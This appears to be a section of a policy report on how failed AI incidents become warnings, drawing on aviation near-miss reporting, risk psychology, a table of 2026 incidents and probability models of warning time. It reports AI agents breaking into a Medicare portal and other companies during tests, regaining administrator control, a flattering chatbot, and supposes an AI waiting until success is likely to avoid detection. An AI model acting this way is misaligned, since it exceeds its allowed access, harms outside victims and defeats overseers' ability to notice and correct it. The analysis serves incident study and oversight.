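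A rule could also require too much reporting. Transluce found tens of thousands of requests on urlquery.net alone that apparently came from AI agents, and a regulator who received a separate report on each would be no better informed. Developers could report totals for routine blocked attempts and give a full account of any case in which an agent gained, or nearly gained, access it should not have had.

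### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has long had a way of collecting reports of near-misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

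The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA staff read each report and may call the reporter for details. They then remove anything that would identify the person. They send out alerts about urgent hazards and add reports to a public database.

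Reporting also protects pilots. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, even if it learns of the violation from another source. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. So a pilot who thinks someone may have noticed a mistake has a selfish reason to report it promptly.

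AI developers have no comparable reason to report incidents. A company that volunteers one gets bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit and a parliamentary hearing, while a rival that keeps quiet may avoid all of these. Governments could offer companies lighter penalties for early reports, or let individual employees report in confidence to a body that can't punish them or their employer. The second option would be closer to the aviation system, where reports come from the pilots themselves rather than the airline's lawyers.

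NASA warns that the number of reports can't show how often an event happens. If an airport has 20 reported near-misses one year and 40 the next, the true number may have risen from 100 to 200, with pilots reporting one in five both years. Or there may have been 100 each year, with pilots reporting 20% of them at first and 40% after a campaign to encourage reporting. The count still gives a minimum, and individual reports can show how a mistake happens, but the trend may reflect only pilots' willingness to report.

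The aviation system also depends on somebody noticing the near-miss, as pilots usually do. On 18 June nobody at OpenAI knew that an agent had entered the Medicare portal, so nobody could report it. Confidential reporting could have shortened the 29 days between discovery and notice, but not the 55 days before discovery.

### When a near-miss looks like a success

Readers may draw the wrong lesson even from a prompt and complete report. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a fictional unmanned space mission who, under time pressure, had skipped a check on a possible design flaw. Everyone read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings: the mission went well, the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived by luck, or the flaw destroyed the mission.

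People rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success, and much lower after the failure, even though the manager had taken the same risk each time. People who worked at NASA showed the same pattern, so experience with real missions did not prevent it.

Dillon and Tinsley also had participants control a simulated Mars rover and decide whether to drive on through weather that might wreck it. Those who learned that the rover had come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to drive than those who had not, although both groups knew the same odds of damage. The earlier escapes seem to have made those odds feel less dangerous.

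In later work with Matthew Cronin, published in 2012, Tinsley and Dillon found that this depends on how people interpret the near-miss. People took more risks after a near-miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, but became more careful if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The researchers found this pattern in decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling. Most of these decisions were about hypothetical situations, so the size of the effect may not be the same in a government or an AI company. Still, the finding gives a practical reason for incident reports to include what would have happened if one circumstance had been different.

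The public statements about Medicare contain both interpretations. Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable". Marles said it was important to reassure Australians that the impact was "relatively minor", and he was right about the impact. But the harm was small largely because the flaw was in a server that held only statistics. The agent was looking for spending figures to answer a question about skin medicines, and it used the weakness it found. If a system that held patient records had a similar flaw, the same behaviour could have exposed them. Whoever kept the statistics apart from the records deserves some of the credit, so the small impact was not just luck, but that separation did not stop the agent from breaking in.

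### Do failed attempts alarm people or reassure them?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that failed attempts by AI systems make poor warnings because they look harmless afterwards. Every failure has a cause, such as a clumsy plan or a firewall that held, and people who study the attempt see that cause first. They can then conclude that the AI was too stupid to be dangerous. Without such a cause, the attempt would have succeeded and come too late to be a warning.

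It can even be reasonable to find failures reassuring, up to a point. In an invented example, an official expects one unauthorised intrusion by an AI agent a year and thinks each has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. She holds the second belief about as firmly as if she had seen 100 intrusions, one of them serious. Then she learns that there were 100 intrusions last year and that none did serious harm. Her total is now one serious case in 200, so she should halve her estimate of the danger from each intrusion, to 0.5%. But if she now expects 100 a year, the number of serious cases she should expect has risen from

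1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year to 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 a year.

Each intrusion looks half as dangerous as before, but the overall danger looks 50 times greater. Someone who hears about harmless failures one at a time will tend to notice only that each one looks less dangerous. To notice the overall increase, people need to know how many attempts there were, and companies have rarely published that number.

The best reply to Gwern is that the failures of 2026 did prompt people to act. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to begin the review that found the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI then blocked live internet access in the training environments concerned and paused tool-based training and evaluation of its most capable models. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that OpenAI also held back a version of Astra that had failed its safety evaluations,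 although no outsider had been hurt. Australia set up a taskforce, reviewed its handling of such incidents and began an investigation with its signals intelligence agency.

These steps were demanding, and they are evidence against the claim that people will always dismiss a failed attempt. But OpenAI had also dismissed some. In June, its staff saw agents scanning its research network for ways into other machines and let the test continue. By August, the agents had broken into another company, that company had announced it, and journalists and members of Congress were asking questions. The later response may therefore show that people act on a failure when its victim speaks publicly. Services Australia could not have done so before OpenAI wrote to it, because it did not know that anything had happened.

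The steps also mainly targeted the fault that people had just seen. Blocking internet access during training prevents an agent from entering a government website that way, but it doesn't remove the agent's willingness to break in when a site refuses a request. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare intrusion and flagged it for staff to review. On Gwern's view, such steps would protect people against the attempts that have already failed but might leave them no better prepared for one that works differently.

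## The cases compared, with a calculation of the chance of warning

The public heard about the Medicare intrusion 97 days after it happened. Other failures became public within days, and some took years. The table below compares the main cases, with times measured from the start of the attempt unless the cell says otherwise. Attribution means that somebody outside the operation, or the agent's developer, established that an AI took part. Disclosure means a public announcement. "Unknown" means that nobody can work out the time from the published accounts. The table omits Romania's election because nobody has established what part AI played in it.

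| Domain and case | Trace left | First to notice | Detection lag | Attribution to AI | Disclosure | Step at which the warning nearly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: GTG-1002 | Requests to Claude | Anthropic | Unknown | At detection | About 2 months after detection | Detection |
| Intrusion: PaperCut | Attacks on servers, attacker's open directory | Unknown, one of several security firms | Within a week | At most 9 days | 9 days | Attribution |
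| Intrusion: Operation Snowball | Transcripts in an open directory | Malbear Labs, as far as is known | Unknown | At detection | Unknown | Detection |
| Agents: Hugging Face | Logs at Hugging Face and on an outside machine | Hugging Face's software | About 2.5 days at most | At most 5 days, 9 to OpenAI | 5 days, 10 for OpenAI's role | Attribution |
| Agents: Claude's break-in of January | Transcripts | Anthropic | At least 6 months | At detection | 7–8 months | Detection |
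| Agents: Claude's break-in of April | Transcripts | Anthropic | 12–16 weeks | At detection | 13–17 weeks | Detection |
| Agents: Claude's package on PyPI | Public package, transcript | PyPI | About an hour | Unknown | Unknown | Attribution |
| Agents: Gemini's break-ins | Test records | Irregular, as far as is known | Unknown | At detection | About 4 months | Disclosure |
| Agents: DseWiki | Public edits | The moderator, as spam | 9 days | About 3 months | 15 weeks | Disclosure |
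| Agents: OpenAI's paused model | Post on GitHub | OpenAI, as far as is known | Unknown | At detection | Unknown | Disclosure |
| Agents: Medicare portal | Transcript | OpenAI | 55 days | At detection | 97 days | Detection |
| Persuasion: r/changemyview | Public comments | Reddit's filters, as fake accounts | Within 2 weeks for most accounts | About 4 months | 5–6 months | Attribution |
| Persuasion: flattering ChatGPT | Users' conversations | Users | Days | Known from the start | Days | Recognition |
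| Persuasion: Takaichi smear | Posts, a status report given to ChatGPT | Unknown | Days | Unknown | At least 2 months | Attribution |
| Persuasion: Burke Institute | Website, social media posts | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | 18 months | Detection |
| Weapons: Kameido | Smell, stored fluid | Neighbours | Same day for the smell, 2 years for the anthrax | No AI involved | 2 years 4 months | Detection |
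| Weapons: Tumbler Ridge | ChatGPT conversations | OpenAI | Unknown | At detection | 8 months after detection | Disclosure |
| Weapons: Miami airport (alleged) | Gemini conversations | Nobody, as far as is known | Unknown | After the man's death | Unknown | Detection |

The PaperCut row is marked "within a week" because Arctic Wolf, another security firm, had linked the attacker's network address to the break-ins by the first weekend of September, according to The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026).

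The last column involves judgement. The Kameido and Tumbler Ridge warnings failed, rather than nearly failed, since people died before anyone acted on them. The Hugging Face row could have "recognition" instead of "attribution", because OpenAI's staff had seen agents misbehave in June without understanding what it meant. No row has "trace", because an attempt that left no trace could not have been included.

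Detection lags vary widely within a domain. AI agents that broke into real companies during tests went unnoticed for between about two and a half days and more than six months. In three other cases, PyPI removed malware, a moderator deleted spam, and Reddit banned fake accounts, all quickly but without realising that an AI was involved. Judged by detection lag alone, all three would count as successes.

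The lag is unknown in seven of the 18 rows, so an average of the rest would mean little. In several of those seven, investigators found an operation already under way and never published its starting date.

### The chance that a recognised failure comes first

The chance of a warning depends on how often attempts succeed and how often people recognise the failures. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds in causing grave harm, and *d* the chance that people recognise a failed one, meaning that it passes all five steps from trace to recognition. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

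- It succeeds, with probability *s*, and there has been no warning.
- It fails and people recognise it, with probability *d*(1 − *s*), so the warning has come first.
- It fails and nobody recognises it, with probability (1 − *d*)(1 − *s*), and everyone waits for the next attempt.

An unrecognised failure leaves the question open, however many of them there are. The chance that the warning comes first is therefore the probability of a recognised failure divided by the combined probability of the two outcomes that settle the matter:

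P = *d*(1 − *s*) / (*s* + *d*(1 − *s*))

Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds. If people recognise half of the failures, P is 0.45 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 82%. If they recognise one failure in twenty, P is 0.045 / (0.10 + 0.045), or about 31%. Nine attempts in ten fail in both cases, but in the second case, the first grave harm comes without a warning about 69% of the time.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (*s*) | *d* = 5% | *d* = 50% | *d* = 100% |
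|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 98% | 99% |
| 10% | 31% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 5% | 33% | 50% |

Even perfect recognition can't raise P above 1 − *s*, because the very first attempt may succeed.

Because *d* is the product of the pass rates at five steps, one low rate is enough to make it small. If four in five failures pass each step, *d* is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and with *s* at 10% the chance of a warning is 75%. If only one in ten passes attribution while the other four steps stay at 80%, *d* falls to about 4% and the chance of a warning to 27%. Doubling the pass rate at attribution to 20% would then raise the chance to 42%, while raising one of the other four steps to 100% would raise it only to 32%. A country whose investigators can't tell an AI intruder from a human one would therefore gain little from stricter publication rules alone.

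All these inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured *s* or *d* for any of the domains, and the table of cases can't be used to estimate *d* because it contains only failures that somebody eventually found. The two confirmed misses in Anthropic's review are compatible with any detection rate up to 78%, even on the narrower question of whether victims notice an agent's break-in.

### What delay costs

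A failure can also be recognised too late. Suppose that successful attacks arrive at random, at an average rate of *m* a year, and that people take *L* years to recognise a particular failure. The chance that no attack has succeeded by then is e^(−*mL*). If none has, the average wait for the next success is still 1/*m* years, because in this model the danger does not build up while people wait. Counting late recognition as a window of zero, the mean usable window is

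W = e^(−*mL*) / *m*

If one attack succeeds per year on average, recognizing a failed attempt after a month leaves an average of about 11 months before an attack succeeds. Recognizing it after a year leaves an average of about 4.4 months, because in 63% of cases an attack succeeds during that year, which leaves no warning time. In the other 37%, people have another full year on average.

If people had understood the Medicare intrusion on the day the Australian government announced it, *L* would be 97 days. The mean window would then be about nine months at one success a year and about one month at four a year.

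People also need time to act. If a government needs six months to write and enforce a rule, *L* has to include that time. A failure recognised after a month would then leave 6.7 months of protection before the next success, instead of 11.

If every recognised failure takes *L* years to recognise, the chance that people recognise one before the first success is P × e^(−*mL*). The results below are for *s* at 10% and one success a year.

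| Share of failures recognised | After one month | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 30% |
| 5% | 29% | 11% |

With these inputs, recognising half of all failures a year late gives about the same chance of warning as recognising one in twenty within a month. An authority that finds nearly all failures but publishes slowly could therefore do no better than one that misses most of them but publishes at once.

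### Attackers who learn from failure

The formulas assume that attempts are independent and that *s*, *d* and *m* never change. The assumption about *s* is the first to fail, because real attackers can learn from failed attempts. On 60 of the PaperCut servers, the attacker could run commands but failed to create an administrator account. The attacker's notes, recovered by Blackpoint Cyber, record that 19 of these servers denied permission, at least 17 could not reach the network they belonged to, and seven did not run Windows. The attacker could then address each fault separately in the next round. GreyNoise reports that on the second day of the campaign, the attacker's system found and fixed a bug in its own software and continued.

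OpenAI's agents improved in a similar way in May, when their message board helped them reach the internet after an earlier attempt had failed. OpenAI also reports that on 19 July agents running on a different model found key material and code left over from the earlier attacks, and used them to regain administrator control of the store without having to repeat the earlier agents' work. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Hugging Face lists "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced" among the things AI has changed for defenders.

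Suppose an attacker learns from each failure, so that the chance of success starts at 10% and doubles each time, to 20%, 40%, 80% and then certainty. If people recognise half of the failures, the chance of a warning is 69%, compared with 82% if the attacker's chance of success stayed at 10%. If they recognise one in twenty, it is 10% rather than 31%. Learning reduces the chance of a warning most where recognition is poor, because the attacker can learn from several unnoticed failures before anyone is likely to respond.

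Attackers also learn from defenders' publications. *Exposed Server Reveals AI-Assisted Phishing Toolkit Behind WebDAV Malware Campaign* (2026), a report by The Hacker News, describes a malware operator who left a server unprotected and was apparently reproducing an attack that the security firm Check Point had documented a year earlier. One of the operator's files kept the example address from Check Point's report. The original trick no longer worked on a recent version of Windows, so the operator prepared 59 test files to try it with other programs. Disclosure can thus raise *s* as well as *d*. That is a reason to fix a flaw before publishing its details, but hardly a reason for silence, since attackers already know about their own failures. Anthropic (2026) notes that publicly available attack software such as PentAGI now reproduces much of the software that GTG-1002 had to build.

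### Failures that are all visible or all hidden

An average value of *d* can be misleading when visibility depends on the attacker. Suppose one attacker will make all the attempts, each with a 10% chance of success. The attacker is equally likely to use a model whose provider recognises every failure or a private copy whose failures nobody else sees. On average, people recognise half of the failures, so the formula would give an 82% chance of a warning. The true chance is 45%, the average of 90% with the monitored model and zero with the private copy. More attempts on the private copy would not raise the chance of a warning, because they would all stay hidden.

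Recognising one failure can also raise the chance of recognising others, including older ones. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's search, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, in the weeks after the attack, Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing. But this means several companies may learn of their incidents only because of one lucky discovery, such as OpenAI's on 20 July.

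### Waiting and rapid growth

An AI that waits until it is likely to succeed avoids the early failures that the calculation depends on. If its first attempt has a 90% chance of success and people recognise half of all failures, the chance of a warning is only 5%. Estimating *s* from the failures of less patient systems would greatly overstate that chance.

The assumption that *m* is constant does not hold when AI capabilities grow rapidly. Suppose successful attacks start at a rate of one a year and the rate doubles every six months. The chance of no success by a given date depends on the expected number of successes by then, which grows faster over time. A failure recognised after one month leaves a mean window of about 5.4 months, roughly half the figure at the constant rate. A failure recognised after a year leaves about eight days, compared with 4.4 months at the constant rate.

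If growth only increases the number of attempts, failures and successes both become more frequent, and P, the chance that a warning comes first, stays the same. People would still have less time to use the warning. If growth also makes each attempt more likely to succeed, both P and the time to use the warning will fall.

The PaperCut campaign is an extreme example of how little time there can be for a warning. By GreyNoise's timeline, the attacker entered more than 223 PaperCut systems within 29 hours of the first break-in. Any failed attempts during those hours could have warned the victims only if somebody had recognised them almost at once. This does not give a value for *m*, because a break-in is far less serious than grave harm, but it shows that monthly or yearly reporting may be too slow for some kinds of attack.

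### Estimating the incidents that nobody has listed

Better estimates of *d* require some idea of how many failures go unseen, which we can get by comparing two independent lists of incidents. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch and see how many of those fish are marked.

Suppose one organisation has a list of 20 incidents and another has a list of 15, with three incidents on both. The first organisation found three of the second's 15, or 20%. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first organisation has probably found about 20% of the total too. Its 20 incidents would then imply a total of about 100. In general,

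*N* ≈ (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) / incidents on both = (20 × 15) / 3 = 100

The two lists contain 32 different incidents between them, so about 68 would be missing from both.

With lists this short, the estimate is very rough. If the true total were 100 and the lists were independent, they would share between one and five incidents about 93% of the time. One shared incident would give an estimate of 300, and five would give 60. There would also be a 2.6% chance of no overlap, in which case the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate.

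Two lists can also fail to overlap because the organisations searched in different places. Anthropic's review covers its own tests, whereas Malbear Labs looks for directories that attackers have left open, so an incident on one list would rarely have any chance of appearing on the other. If the two lists had nothing in common, we could not tell from that whether many incidents had gone unseen.

Lists that depend on the same lucky clue cause the opposite error. Blackpoint Cyber, GreyNoise and Arctic Wolf all identified the PaperCut attacker's address. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker’s AI Toolkit*, published by the security company Hunt.io on 15 October, also reconstructs the campaign from the attacker's open directories. Malbear found Operation Snowball in the same kind of directory. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes another exposed server, active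 since at least September 2025, whose operator had carried out more than 900 successful attacks with Claude Code's help. Two security firms' lists would probably share many incidents because the same attackers had been careless.

Suppose 40 out of 100 attackers leave their files exposed. Two research teams each search for exposed files and each find 20 of these careless attackers, with ten in common. The formula gives (20 × 20) / 10 = 40, which is the number of careless attackers and leaves out the other 60. More searches of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 100.

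A better pair might be an AI provider's list of customers it caught attacking organisations and an incident-response company's list of victims, because the provider detects attacks from requests to its model and the response company from damage to computers. The lists would still be somewhat dependent, since a large, noisy campaign is more likely to appear on both. Attackers who run open-weight models would never appear on the provider's list, so the estimate could cover only attacks that used that provider's model. A third list would help analysts check whether the first two overlapped more than independent lists should.

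Analysts would also have to know when two entries describe the same incident, which is hard when a report leaves out the victims' names, as CERT-In's advisory did. In the example with lists of 20 and 15, missing one of the three matches would raise the estimate from 100 to 150. A trusted body could compare the names in confidence and publish only the number of matches, so that others could estimate how many incidents remain unseen without learning who the victims were.
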